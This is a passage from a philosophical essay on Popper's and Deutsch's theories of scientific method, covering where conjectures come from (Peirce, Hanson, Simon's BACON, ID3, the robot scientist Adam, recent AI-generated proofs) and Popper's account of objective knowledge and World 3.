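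Bradley defends the rule by arguing that a theory that gives *a*₁ a probability of 1/2 would explain a frequency of about a half. If the frequency is very different, reality does not conform to the explanation, which is what Deutsch says a problem is. The rule spells out what makes a theory of this kind problematic, much as Deutsch's first mark does for theories in general, rather than making the theory problematic by decree.

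This is a good reply to the complaint that the rule is only about behaviour. Deutsch's three marks are also rules of method, and he agrees with Popper that such rules are conventions which people propose and criticise. He can still say that his marks apply to every theory alike, while the rule about frequencies gives special treatment to one kind. But Bradley can answer that the rule only applies the first mark to theories about frequencies. Their main disagreement is that Bradley assumes "It had a probability of 1/2" can explain why something happened about half the time, while Deutsch assumes it cannot. Deutsch is right that the probability does not entail the frequency, but he does not require an explanation to be a deduction.

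Bradley also asks what scientists should do if the world really is random. Deutsch describes a relevant experiment. According to some rivals of Everettian theory, quantum systems collapse at random into one of their possible states. In principle, physicists could build an interference experiment that must give *a*₁ if Everettian theory is true, but could give other results if the collapses are real. Deutsch says that any result other than *a*₁ would refute Everettian theory. If the frequencies of the results also matched the collapse theory's probabilities, he would consider this a new problem, because he denies that a random law could explain the match.

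This is hard to reconcile with his definition of refutation, which requires a rival theory that is a good explanation. He holds that physicists can reject collapse theories as bad explanations without an experiment. If so, the surprising result should make Everettian theory problematic but could not refute it. If the result would refute Everettian theory, a theory with random events can be a good explanation after all.

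## Where conjectures come from

On Deutsch's definition, nobody can refute a theory until somebody has thought of a good rival to it. Science therefore depends on new ideas, and neither Popper nor Deutsch gives instructions for having them.

Popper thought that inventing a theory neither requires logical analysis nor allows it. He believed every discovery contains "an irrational element", and he quoted Einstein's remark that no logical path leads to the most general laws of physics. But he offered this as a personal opinion and wrote that his arguments did not depend on it. His critics have mostly tried to show that there is a logic of discovery, or at least a method. If they are right, he was wrong about how theories are invented, but his account of testing might still be correct.

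### Discovery and justification

Popper distinguished arriving at an idea from assessing it. Philosophers usually call these the *context of discovery* and the *context of justification*, terms associated with Reichenbach. Followers of Popper deny that anyone justifies theories, so Miller (2018), in *Machine Guessing*, prefers "invention" and "evaluation".

The main reason for separating a theory's origin from its evaluation is that a strange origin does not make a theory worse. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene while dozing, when he saw a snake seize its own tail. Chemists accepted the ring because it explained, among other things, why replacing one of benzene's six hydrogen atoms with chlorine always gives the same compound. In a ring all six positions are alike, whereas in a chain the ends would differ from the middle.

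William Whewell, a historian and philosopher of science, had made a similar distinction in the 1840s. He wrote that discovery depends on "some happy thought, of which we cannot trace the origin", and that no rules lead to it. But he did not regard happy thoughts as wild guesses. He compared a lucky observation to the spark that fires a gun someone has already loaded and aimed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* explains that discovery, for him, also included the long work of making the thought precise and fitting it to the facts.

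If discovery includes this work, much of discovery is plainly open to reason. Popper could agree, because he would call the work criticism. He wrote that when scientists judge, alter or reject their own inspirations, a theory of method describes the logic of what they are doing. The remaining dispute is about how the idea itself arrives.

### Whether experience can suggest a theory

Hume thought that people get ideas from experience, by noticing that one thing follows another and generalising, even though logic doesn't justify doing so. Miller argues that people don't get ideas this way, because there is no definite process of generalising for a mind to carry out.

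Suppose a child touches a kettle and gets burnt. The child could conclude that kettles burn, that shiny things burn, that everything in the kitchen burns, or that things burn anyone who touches them with the left hand. Miller calls the particular action *a* and the particular outcome that followed *c*. To learn a general lesson, the child must classify *a* as an action of some type *X* and *c* as an outcome of some type *Z*, and expect a *Z* to follow every *X*. But *a* belongs to countless types, and nothing in the event shows which is the right one. Further burns would exclude some types, but any finite number of events still have countless features in common.

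Miller concludes that experience never suggests hypotheses and can only exclude them. The hypothesis has to come first, and the right features to generalise are those in the hypotheses that survive later experience. He allows that animals inherit some expectations. Newly hatched goslings, for example, follow the first suitable moving thing they see. He also thinks animals inherit a general expectation that there will be regularities, which does not specify what they are.

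A 1966 experiment by John Garcia and Robert Koelling illustrates how much inheritance can contribute. They let rats drink flavoured water while lights flashed and a device clicked, then made some of the rats ill and gave others electric shocks. The rats that had been ill later avoided the flavour but not the lights and clicks, while the shocked rats did the reverse. All of them had tasted, seen and heard much the same things. Their nervous systems apparently connected illness more readily with taste, and pain more readily with sights and sounds.

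The experiment supports Miller's point that an event does not determine how to generalise it. But it also shows that experience can help produce a hypothesis, if the rats' expectations count as hypotheses. A rat that had never been ill would not have come to avoid the flavour. Miller's conclusion is right if "suggest" means "single out without help from anything else". But in the ordinary sense, an experience can suggest a hypothesis with the help of existing expectations, as smoke suggests fire to someone who already expects fires to smoke.

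Miller would probably reply that such expectations are themselves guesses, some of which natural selection has preserved. His considered claim is that all knowledge *eventually* depends on blind conjecture. This is plausible, but a particular scientist's conjecture could still be far from blind.

### Peirce on abduction

Charles Sanders Peirce, an American philosopher and scientist, thought that forming a hypothesis was a kind of reasoning. In lectures he gave in 1903 he called it *abduction*, and said that it was the only logical operation that introduces a new idea. Deduction works out what follows from a hypothesis, and induction, as he used the word, tests it. His schema for abduction was roughly this:

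1. Someone observes a surprising fact *C*.
2. If *A* were true, *C* would be a matter of course.
3. So there is reason to suspect that *A* is true.

For example, Uranus strays from its predicted path. We would expect this if an unknown planet were pulling on it, so there is reason to suspect that one exists.

But *A* already appears in the second line, so an astronomer who can state that premise has already thought of the unknown planet. The argument only gives a reason to take the thought seriously. Peirce acknowledged in the same lectures that nobody can conjecture *A* by abduction until its whole content is present in the premise. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1958 that abduction therefore cannot introduce the new idea. Elsewhere in the lectures, Peirce called hypotheses guesses and said that people cannot give an exact reason for their best ones.

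Another of Peirce's arguments causes more difficulty for the view that conjectures are blind. A physicist might consider trillions of hypotheses about any strange phenomenon, yet physicists often reach a nearly correct one after a handful of attempts. Peirce thought this could not be luck, and that human minds must have some natural affinity with the truth.

Popper's followers can explain part of this success without such an affinity. A physicist starts with theories that earlier criticism has improved, and these exclude most of the trillions of possible guesses. We also remember the successes better than the failures. For example, physicists have been guessing at a theory that unites gravity with quantum theory for most of a century, and they have not yet agreed on one. This explanation still implies that a trained physicist's guesses are much better than random ones because of what the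 physicist knows.

Many philosophers now use "abduction" differently, to mean *inference to the best explanation*, which is comparing several hypotheses and inferring that the best one is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers think people often reason this way, but that the form and standing of the inference are disputed. Miller points out that hypotheses cannot arise this way, because there must already be hypotheses to compare.

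### Kepler's reasons for suggesting an ellipse

In *Patterns of Discovery* (1958), the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson tried to repair Peirce's account. He distinguished reasons for *accepting* a hypothesis from reasons for *suggesting* it. His version of the schema replaces the hypothesis *A* with a type of hypothesis, *H*. If some hypothesis of type *H* would make the surprising facts a matter of course, there is good reason to work out a hypothesis of that type. A scientist can therefore have a reason to look for a certain type of theory before having a particular one.

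Hanson's main example was Kepler's discovery that Mars moves in an ellipse. Kepler began with a circle, as astronomers had done since antiquity. One of his early theories differed from Tycho Brahe's observations by up to 8 minutes of arc, about a quarter of the apparent width of the full moon. Kepler trusted the observations too much to ignore the difference. He then calculated Mars's distance from the sun at several points and found that the planet came inside the circle at the sides. He tried an egg-shaped orbit, but it was too narrow. The true path seemed to lie about halfway between the egg and the circle, and after further mistakes he saw that an ellipse would fit.

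He was working with a tiny difference. The width of an ellipse with eccentricity *e* is √(1 − *e*²) times its length. For Mars, *e* is about 0.093, so the orbit is only 0.4% narrower than it is long.

Hanson was surely right that Kepler had reasons for trying an ellipse before he had adequate reasons for accepting one. But Hanson's schema does not describe those reasons well. It is too permissive, since an egg-shaped orbit would also have made it unsurprising that Mars comes inside the circle, and Kepler tried an egg first. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that historians no longer accept Hanson's reconstruction, and that the schema does not explain how someone first thinks of the idea.

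Kepler's reasons fit Popper's account better than Hanson supposed, because they came from refuted guesses. The circle was too wide and the egg too narrow, so the next guess had to lie between them. This also suggests that Popper exaggerated the role of inspiration, since criticism of one theory can contribute much to the next. Le Verrier guessed that an unseen planet was disturbing Uranus, but he then found the planet's position by calculation.

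Deutsch's criteria for a bad explanation also give scientists some guidance in forming conjectures, though his method has no rules for doing so. A scientist who knows what is wrong with an idea knows something about what a better one must be like.

### Simon and the search for patterns

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, answered Popper in a 1973 paper called "Does Scientific Discovery Have a Logic?". He thought it odd that a book called *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* should deny that there is any such logic. Simon proposed that discovering a law means finding a pattern in data, which lets one describe the data more briefly. Consider these letters:

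A B M C D M E F M G H M

One way to find the pattern is to generate every possible rule, starting with the shortest, and check each against the letters. A quicker way is to look for repetition. M occupies every third place, and the letters in between run through the alphabet. Looking for repetition does not always work, but if it usually finds patterns sooner, people who want to find patterns ought to use it. For Simon, a logic of discovery is a theory of which search methods are efficient.

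Simon avoided Hume's problem by separating the discovery of a pattern from the expectation that it will continue. The rule describes these twelve letters correctly whether or not the next one is I. Whether it holds for further letters has to be tested later, as Popper would have wished. So the case against induction does not refute Simon's proposal.

He and others built programs to show that such searches could find real laws. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes one series of them, called BACON, as a key early achievement. Patrick Langley, Gary Bradshaw, Jan Żytkow and Simon developed it and named it after Francis Bacon, who in 1620 had proposed a way of reaching general truths from tables of observations. In simplified form, the program used three rules of thumb, or *heuristics*:

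- If a quantity has nearly the same value in every case, propose that it is constant.
- If two quantities increase together, calculate their ratio.
- If one quantity increases as another decreases, calculate their product.

These are enough to reach Kepler's third law. Let *D* be a planet's mean distance from the sun, in units of the Earth's distance, and *P* the time it takes to orbit, in years.

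| Planet | *D* | *P* | *D*/*P* | *D*²/*P* | *D*³/*P*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 0.439 | 2.283 | 1.001 |

1. *D* and *P* increase together, so the program calculates *D*/*P*.
2. *D*/*P* decreases as *D* increases, so it multiplies them and gets *D*²/*P*.
3. *D*²/*P* increases as *D*/*P* decreases, so it multiplies these and gets *D*³/*P*².
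4. *D*³/*P*² is nearly constant, so it proposes that *D*³/*P*² is the same for every planet.

The program has to tolerate small differences, because it would miss the law if it accepted only exact equality. Jupiter's value is 1.0014 to four decimal places. Rounding accounts for some of the excess over 1, but about 0.001 of it is real and comes from Jupiter's mass.

Kepler published this law in 1619, more than twenty years after he began looking for a connection between the planets' distances and their periods. But he had to do much that BACON did not. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites an objection by Donald Gillies, a philosopher who had studied in Popper's department, that the program could not determine which data were relevant, which of them to relate, or what form of law to look for. Its programmers gave it the distance *D* and the period *P*. Using a planet's mean distance from the sun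 meant assuming that planets go round the sun, which was still controversial in Kepler's time.

BACON's result is also only a regularity. It does not explain anything in Deutsch's sense, because it does not describe what makes the planets obey it. Newton's theory does. For a circular orbit, the sun's attraction has to supply the acceleration that keeps the planet on its circle:

*GM*/*D*² = 4π²*D*/*P*²

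Rearranging gives *D*³/*P*² = *GM*/4π², which is the same for every planet because *M* is the mass of the sun. Multiplying and dividing *D* and *P* would never lead anyone to the idea that the sun attracts the planets. Later versions of BACON could introduce new quantities, including one that behaved like mass, but these were numbers that simplified the equations, without any explanation of what mass is.

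A search for patterns can also find coincidences. In the eighteenth century Johann Titius and Johann Bode noticed that the planets' distances, in the units of the table, roughly follow the formula

*D* = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ

with *n* = 0 for Venus, 1 for Earth, 2 for Mars and so on. It gave 19.6 for the next planet beyond Saturn, and in 1781 William Herschel discovered Uranus at 19.2. It gave 2.8 for the gap between Mars and Jupiter, and in 1801 Giuseppe Piazzi found Ceres there. Then it gave 38.8 for Neptune, whose distance is 30.1. By Simon's standard, finding this formula was as much a discovery as finding Kepler's law. Until Neptune turned up, the best reason for suspecting it was that nobody could explain it.

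Popper's followers have a further reply, which applies to any method of discovery. For the three planets in the table, the formula

*D*³/*P*² = 1 + *k*(*D* − 1)(*D* − 1.524)(*D* − 5.203)

fits as well as Kepler's law does, whatever number one chooses for *k*, because the added term is zero for each of them. BACON never considers such formulas, because it builds only simple ones. Its heuristics therefore contain a guess about what laws of nature are like. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1960 that this is true of every efficient search. When a search does better than blind trial, it uses knowledge that came from blind trials at some earlier time.

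Simon could accept all of this. A method of discovery may rest on guesses and still be better than its rivals. Popper's own rules for testing theories are also proposals open to criticism, and he did not think this made them worthless. So the reply does not show that a theory of method must exclude discovery. Deutsch might say that good heuristics are knowledge about particular subjects, such as planets or molecules, and that each science has to find its own. That is often true, but Kepler's case suggests that at least one heuristic applies in every science, which is to look closely at how the last theory failed.

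### Whether learning machines perform induction

Popper called induction a myth. Gillies (2001), in *Popper and computer induction*, recalls hearing him say so in a 1967 lecture and being completely convinced for many years. Gillies changed his mind because of machine learning. In a 1996 book he argued that induction must exist because computer programs now make inductive inferences.

Datteri, Hosni and Tamburrini (2005), in *Machine Learning from Examples*, identify a program called ID3 as the main basis for his claim. ID3, which Ross Quinlan developed, learns to classify things from examples. Suppose that it receives data on five kinds of mushroom:

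| Kind | Bad smell | Red cap | White gills | Poisonous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | no | yes | no | no |
| 4 | no | no | yes | no |
| 5 | no | no | no | no |

The program looks for the feature that best separates the poisonous kinds from the edible ones. It measures how mixed a group is by its *entropy*. If a fraction *p* of the group is poisonous, the entropy is

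−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

Entropy is 1 for an even mixture and 0 for a group whose members are all alike. With two poisonous kinds out of five, it is 0.97. Dividing the kinds by smell produces two groups, each with an entropy of 0. Dividing them by cap or by gills leaves an average of 0.95, which is barely lower. So ID3 uses smell, then stops because there is nothing left to separate. Its rule is that mushrooms are poisonous if they smell bad and edible otherwise.

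ID3 produced this rule from particular cases, without anyone writing it into the program, and the rule also applies to mushrooms that nobody has examined. So Gillies seems entitled to call this induction.

But the data do not determine the rule. Three yes-or-no features allow eight kinds of mushroom, and the table leaves out three of them. Each of the three could be poisonous or edible, so 2³ = 8 rules agree with all the data. For each missing kind, four of these rules classify it as poisonous and four as edible. ID3 arrives at one rule because its design favours informative features and short rules. This is Miller's argument about the kettle in numerical form. The choice of features matters just as much. A young death cap has no bad smell, and someone who trusted the rule and ate one could die.

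Datteri and colleagues go further and describe the program's reasoning as deduction. The program's verdict on a new mushroom follows logically from the program's built-in assumptions, the examples and the description of the mushroom, taken together. The assumptions would include something like "the shortest rule that fits these examples is correct". If the verdict is wrong, then an assumption or an example is at fault, just as when a prediction fails in physics.

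This redescription is correct but proves less than it seems to, because any inference becomes a deduction if one adds a suitable premise. Adding "Nature is uniform" would do this for Hume's example of bread, yet nobody concludes that people who expect bread to nourish them are reasoning deductively. The redescription helps by identifying *B* as what would need justifying.

The record of such programs does not justify *B* either. ID3 often *overfits*, meaning it picks up coincidences in its examples. Datteri and colleagues cite an experiment in which overfitting made ID3's rules 10 to 25% less accurate on most of five learning tasks. Programmers can detect some overfitting by testing the rules on held-back examples, but then they assume that those examples are representative. Hume's argument also applies to the inference that the program will do well again because it has done well before.

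Robots that learn by trial and error depend on similar assumptions. Datteri and colleagues discuss one that adjusts its settings as it tries to reach a goal. Its designers could have it keep further from obstacles when it stops making progress, which helps it get round clusters of them, or go closer, which helps when obstacles are evenly spread with narrow gaps. Each strategy does badly in the other's surroundings, so the robot learns successfully only if its designers have correctly assumed which kind of surroundings it will face.

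Miller therefore regards learning machines as impressive engineering with no significance for the theory of method. He thinks their supposed inductions are either guesses or procedures that somebody has guessed will suit the task. Hartmann (2004), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Methodological Implications*, had objected to a related argument by Gillies about Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities. Hartmann points out that researchers may prefer a tool because it is easy to use, and that its popularity does not settle any philosophical question about method.

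These replies answer the claim that machines have shown induction to be justified, but not the claim that induction happens. Miller adopts the convention that rules constrain inferences but not guesses. ID3 follows rules from the examples to its generalisation, so by his convention it makes an inference, even if someone had to guess the rules. ID3 is a counterexample if Popper meant that no procedure leads from many observations to a general theory, but not if he meant that no such procedure gives anyone a reason to trust its results. Popper asserted both, but his view of science needs only the second, more modest claim.

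### Machines that make conjectures

BACON and ID3 worked on data that people gave them. The robot scientist Adam, which King and his colleagues built in Britain in the 2000s, also carried out experiments, using yeast. Biochemists knew that certain reactions occur in yeast cells and that enzymes must speed them up, but they did not know which genes produced some of these enzymes. Adam looked for yeast genes resembling genes that produce the same enzymes in other organisms, and conjectured that they did the same job. It then deduced how yeast without a particular gene should grow when fed certain substances, grew the yeast, and compared the results with its predictions.

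King's team reported in 2009 that Adam could start more than a thousand such experiments a day. It had tested 20 hypotheses about the genes for 13 enzymes, and its results supported 12 that had no previous evidence. The team confirmed some of its conclusions by hand. Yeast has about 6,000 genes, so there were about 78,000 possible hypotheses of the form "this gene produces that enzyme". Adam used what biologists already knew to choose which of these to test, so its conjectures were not blind.

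Adam followed Popper's cycle of conjecture, deduction and test. But its designers had fixed the form of every conjecture it could make, so it could not have proposed that heredity depends on genes. King writes that getting a machine to invent concepts its designers did not specify remains a central, unresolved challenge.

Deutsch emphasizes this distinction in *The Beginning of Infinity*. When a program produces something clever, he asks whether the program or the programmer created the knowledge in it. By that test, most of the credit for BACON's law belongs to the people who chose the variables and heuristics. Deutsch thinks machines could be creative, because the laws of physics allow a universal computer to simulate any physical object, including a brain, so some program must be capable of everything a creative person does. But he thinks that nobody yet knows how such a program works,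 and that nobody will write one without a better theory of creativity.

Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, develops this position into an objection to large language models. A language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, and its design fixes the set of ways it could do so. Training selects one of these ways and never adds new ones. Thomas argues that a real conjecture sometimes has to change the range of hypotheses being considered, for instance by introducing a new mechanism, and that training cannot do this.

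The argument confuses the fixed family, which consists of ways to predict text, with the range of possible theories about the world. A text can state any theory that people can put into words, including one with concepts nobody has used before. Newton also wrote with a fixed alphabet, and presumably his brain had a limited range of possible states. Whether a model will produce a good new idea depends on much more than the family it belongs to, and the way to find out is to see what models produce.

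By late 2026 AI systems had produced many ideas. One example concerns the *minimum spanning tree*, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every point in a network. Since the 1990s computer scientists had known a method that finds it by making random choices and takes, on average, a time proportional to the number of links. They did not know whether a method without random choices could be as fast. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted one that is. Scott Aaronson (November 2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The three researchers verified, simplified and clarified those ideas.

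A month earlier, OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, finding answers even slightly better than those of standard methods is very hard. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, judged that the proof contains a completely new construction.

So a mechanical process can supply the main idea of a discovery when no person has. If Popper's "irrational element" was something no machine could provide, these discoveries did not need it. But they support his claim that assessment does not depend on origin, since Khanna, Putterman and Song could check the algorithm without knowing how the model had arrived at it.

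Deutsch may also still be right that nobody understands creativity, but his expectation that we must understand it before we can build something creative looks doubtful. Engineers train these models instead of writing out their knowledge line by line, and cannot fully explain how a trained model reaches a particular idea. Natural selection produced creative brains without anyone understanding creativity.

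Deutsch now puts more weight on how a thinker chooses problems. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports his answer to a test proposed by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Deutsch would be convinced that a future model was a general intelligence if it solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had picked that problem and how it had found the solution. The spanning-tree problem does not meet this standard, because it was already famous. But the standard is for judging whether a model is a general intelligence. On Deutsch's own account of method, who chose the problem makes no difference to how good a theory of quantum gravity is.

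It remains undecided whether such a model infers its ideas or guesses them and keeps the good ones. Every step of the computation follows rules, so Miller's convention seems to make the whole process an inference. But the rules determine how the next piece of text is chosen, usually with some randomness. They do not lead from a problem to its solution the way ID3's rules lead from the table to a classification of mushrooms. At the level of ideas, the model may make many attempts and abandon most of them.

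The answer depends partly on how a failed attempt affects the next one. If the model learns nothing from the failure, it is guessing and selecting. If each failure narrows what it tries next, as Kepler's failures with circular and egg-shaped orbits did for him, its guesses are also a product of reasoning. Mathematics suits guesswork unusually well, because a computer can check a fully formal proof and reject a bad one at once. No such check exists for an explanation of the seasons or of Mercury's orbit, so finding its flaws takes longer.

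## Theories and arguments considered apart from anyone's belief

Popper thought that scientific knowledge consists of theories and arguments that anyone can examine, and that nobody's state of mind is part of them. On this view, chemists could assess Kekulé's ring structure for benzene without asking whether anyone believed it, just as they could assess it without asking how he had thought of it. In *Objective Knowledge* (1972), Popper complained that philosophers since Descartes had mostly studied what a person means by "I know" or "I believe".

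### Two senses of knowledge

Popper distinguished two senses of the word "knowledge". In the *subjective* sense, knowledge is a state of mind or a disposition to behave or react, such as a doctor's expectation that a fever will fall. In the *objective* sense, it consists of problems, theories and arguments as such. Popper calls this "knowledge without a knower" (quoted in Schramm, *Methodological Objectivism and Critical Rationalist 'Induction'*), because it does not depend on anyone's claiming to know it, believing it or acting on it. It also doesn't have to be true. Newton's theory is objective knowledge in Popper's sense, even though Popper thought it false.

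He paired the distinction with a rule. When a logical problem is at stake, he translated psychological terms into objective ones:

| Psychological term | Popper's translation |
|---|---|
| Belief | Statement, or explanatory theory |
| Impression | Observation statement, or test statement |
| Justification of a belief | Justification of the claim that a theory is true |

Le Verrier believed there was a planet close to the sun. A biographer may ask how strong this belief was and what caused it. Popper's translation replaces the belief with the statement that such a planet exists. The questions are then what follows from the statement and whether it conflicts with what astronomers have seen.

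Schramm objects that the last translation achieves nothing, since a claim needs somebody to make it just as a belief needs a believer. He points out that "belief", "claim" and "knowledge" can each mean either a person's attitude or its content, the thing believed or claimed. This is a fair criticism of Popper's wording, but we can use his distinction to repair the rule by replacing the attitude with its content, whichever word we use.

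Popper (1978) drew this distinction in *Three Worlds*, a lecture at the University of Michigan. His example was Leonardo da Vinci, who often thought that someone could build a machine that flies like a bird. Each time, a different event took place in his mind, but the content was the same. The content is roughly what a translator tries to preserve. Popper credited Bernard Bolzano, Gottlob Frege and Heinrich Gomperz with earlier versions of the distinction. Hardly anyone disputes it, but there is disagreement about how much of the theory of knowledge one can do with contents alone.

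Popper distinguished three worlds. *World 1* contains physical things, *World 2* contains mental states and events, and *World 3* contains the products of the human mind, including theories, arguments and works of art. A copy of Newton's *Principia* belongs to World 1, a student's struggle to follow it to World 2, and the theory itself to World 3. Many philosophers have thought this extravagant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper expected the charge that he was turning abstractions into things, and was content to call the contents of World 3 abstract objects if people preferred. His account of method doesn't require a third world, since one can hold that a theory contradicts an observation report without deciding whether theories exist in a realm of their own.

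### Consequences that nobody foresaw

Popper's main argument is that logical relations hold between the contents of thoughts, never between mental events. A person can believe both a statement and its negation, as Schramm also notes, but the two statements cannot both be true. The incompatibility is therefore between the statements rather than the acts of believing them, and it holds even if nobody has noticed it. For example, Newton's theory contradicted Galileo's law of falling bodies even while Newton was using that law as a partial premise for the theory.

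Theories also have consequences that their authors did not foresee. Einstein published the special theory of relativity in 1905. Later that year he found that it implied something he had not put in the paper. If a body takes in energy *E*, its mass rises from *M* to *M*′, where

*M*′ − *M* = *E*/*c*²

and *c* is the speed of light. This is now usually written *E* = *mc*². Popper credits the physicist Paul Langevin with first seeing that it might explain how the sun can give off so much energy. The sun radiates about 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules a second, and dividing by *c*² gives a loss of some four million tonnes of mass every second. All this followed from the theory in Einstein's first paper, together with the measured brightness of the sun, before anybody believed it.

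Arithmetic provides a purer case. An article in The New York Review of Books observes that whoever invented the natural numbers surely did not intend there to be prime numbers. Nor did anyone decide how many there would be. Euclid proved that no finite list contains them all:

1. Multiply the primes on the list together and add 1.
2. The result leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any prime on the list.
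3. But every whole number above 1 has a prime factor, so this one has a prime factor that is not on the list.

For the list 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 the result is 30,031, which is 59 × 509. Neither factor is on the list.

One could reply that an undiscovered consequence of a theory is only a thought somebody might have. Popper came close to saying this himself when he described a theory as the content of possible as well as actual thoughts. The reply does not weaken his view, because what a person would find by reasoning correctly from a theory does not depend on what anyone has believed about it.

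Popper thought that putting an idea into words makes it easier to criticise. While it is only a thought, it is part of the person who has it, and hard for that person to criticise. Once it is stated, other people can find consequences in it that its author missed. *Objectivity of Knowledge and Autonomy of the Cultural World* (Grigoriev, 2008) recounts Popper's comparison between an amoeba and Einstein. Both solve problems, but an amoeba may die of a mistaken expectation, while Einstein can treat his solutions as something outside himself and reject them.

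### If only the libraries survived

*Objective Knowledge* also contains two thought experiments. In the first, a catastrophe destroys all our machines and tools, along with everything anyone remembers about making and using them. The libraries and our ability to learn from them survive. Popper thought that after much suffering people could rebuild their world. In the second, the libraries are destroyed too, so the ability to learn from books is useless. He thought civilisation would then not return for many thousands of years.

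People's minds are in the same condition in both cases, so the difference must come from the books. A *physicalist*, who thinks that only physical things exist, can accept this, because books are physical. Popper could answer that the survivors would do as well with different editions, or with translations they could read. These might have little in common physically, so what matters is the content they share. The physicalist can then describe this content as a power to affect readers in similar ways. The experiment doesn't settle whether World 3 exists, but it makes it plausible that knowledge can outlast everyone who believed it, which is what matters for Popper's view of science.

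A book's usefulness depends on people's ability to learn from it, which is itself knowledge in the subjective sense. Nobody can read the Linear A script on clay tablets from Crete, so whatever is on them is at present no use to anyone. Popper accepted that somebody has to grasp a theory before it can change anything in the physical world. But he thought a *possible* reader was enough to make something objective knowledge. His example was a book of logarithms that a computer has calculated and printed, most of which nobody will ever look at.

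### Which theories count as known

Schramm questions what could make a proposition knowledge if nobody has to be aware of it, and compares a proposition that somebody knows, believes or at least has in mind with one that has never occurred to anybody. Each is true or false, has consequences and contradicts other propositions. No logical property marks one of them as known. For instance, the formula for the extra motion of Mercury's orbit had the same consequences in 1815 as in 1915, so explaining how it became part of human knowledge requires mentioning Einstein.

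Rahman, Redmond and Clerbout make a similar point in *Objective Knowledge and the not Dispensability of Epistemic Subjects*. They quote Popper's assertion that World 3 contains theories and arguments that nobody has produced or understood, and perhaps nobody ever will. It is awkward to call something knowledge if nobody may ever grasp it.

Schramm's argument works against anyone who wants to define objective knowledge by logic alone, but it doesn't show that objective knowledge requires belief. The known formula differs from the unknown one because somebody has stated it, and people can state things they don't believe. If Einstein had published the formula as a curiosity that he took to be false, astronomers could still have tested it. Schramm counts merely entertaining a proposition as an attitude, so he is right that the definition must include people, as authors and readers. Deutsch's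 method already includes them, since it assumes that someone has conjectured the theories.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen raised a more technical difficulty in 1980. Popper's World 3 contains rival theories, some of which contradict each other, and the consequences of theories, including those nobody has drawn. Suppose World 3 contains both *A* and ¬*A*, along with everything that follows from its contents, and let *B* be any statement.

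1. *A* entails "*A* or *B*".
2. "*A* or *B*" and ¬*A* together entail *B*.
3. So World 3 contains *B*.

World 3 would contain every statement, so nobody could add to it. This would defeat Popper's purpose in introducing World 3, which was to describe how knowledge grows.

The obvious defence, keeping the theories apart, works only for theories that don't contradict themselves. Let Cn(*T*) be the set of consequences of a theory *T*, and let *N* and *E* be Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity. Neither Cn(*N*) nor Cn(*E*) contains every statement. Only the set of consequences of *N* and *E* combined does, and nobody proposes combining them. But Frege's system of logic contradicts itself, as Bertrand Russell discovered in 1902, so every statement that can be expressed in the system follows from it. Popper could hardly exclude Frege's system from World 3, since Russell's discovery is a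 clear example of objective criticism.

Ilkka Niiniluoto, a Finnish philosopher who has defended World 3, treats its contents as things people have made, not as parts of a timeless realm like Plato's. Someone who holds this view can say that World 3 has contained Frege's system since Frege devised it. They can add that if a statement follows from the system, this is a fact about the system, as a mountain's height is a fact about the mountain, and not another thing in World 3. On this view, Cohen's argument fails because World 3 does not contain everything that follows from its contents.

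Popper would have to stop saying that World 3 already contains theories nobody has thought of. He had reason to stop anyway because, as Grigoriev points out, a world made up of theories and all their logical consequences would be static, whereas Popper insisted that World 3 is man-made and changing. The argument from unforeseen consequences does not depend on that claim, since Einstein's equation followed from his theory before he derived it, whether or not the equation counts as a separate object.

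### Whether Popper changed the subject

Popper opened *Objective Knowledge* by saying that he thought he had solved the problem of induction. He had first reformulated the problem using his translation rule. In his version, we take some test statements as true and consider two opposite claims about a universal theory, one that it is true and one that it is false. The question is whether the test statements can justify either claim.

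Schramm thinks this wording hides a confusion. If "claim" means a statement, Popper is asking what follows from what. Test statements can contradict a law but cannot entail it, and Schramm knows of no relevant philosopher of the last century who denied this, least of all anyone in the Vienna Circle. If "claim" means somebody's act of claiming, Popper's question is much closer to Hume's, but logic cannot answer it. Hume asked whether *people* can reasonably believe a general law when they have only particular observations. Schramm borrows Musgrave's phrase and says that Popper "changed the subject".

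Popper did try to draw a conclusion about psychology from logic. He proposed a *principle of transference*, that what is true in logic is true in psychology, and concluded that people do not reason by induction because no inductive inference is valid. This is a poor argument, because people accept invalid inferences every day. Even if the principle were true, it would concern how people think, whereas Schramm's version of Hume's question is about what it is reasonable for them to think.

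So Schramm is right about Hume's question, but that doesn't mean Popper was wrong to ask a different one. Astronomers before Newton asked what keeps the planets moving. Newton's answer was, in effect, that nothing needs to, and that astronomers should ask what bends the planets' paths. Popper similarly thought that the old question mistakenly assumed science needs justified beliefs. If scientists can propose theories and find errors in them without such beliefs, then Hume's argument doesn't threaten science, even if nobody ever answers it.

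Newton could dismiss the question of what pushes the planets because he could explain why a moving planet needs no push. To dismiss the problem of induction in the same way, Popper has to show that a scientist can do everything science requires without ever needing a reasonable belief. Schramm thinks this is impossible because rational action requires rational belief. And people who are not doing science still want to know whether it is reasonable to expect the next loaf of bread to nourish them. Popper would have been more accurate if he had announced that he had shown science does not depend on solving the problem.

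### Whether epistemology can leave out the knower

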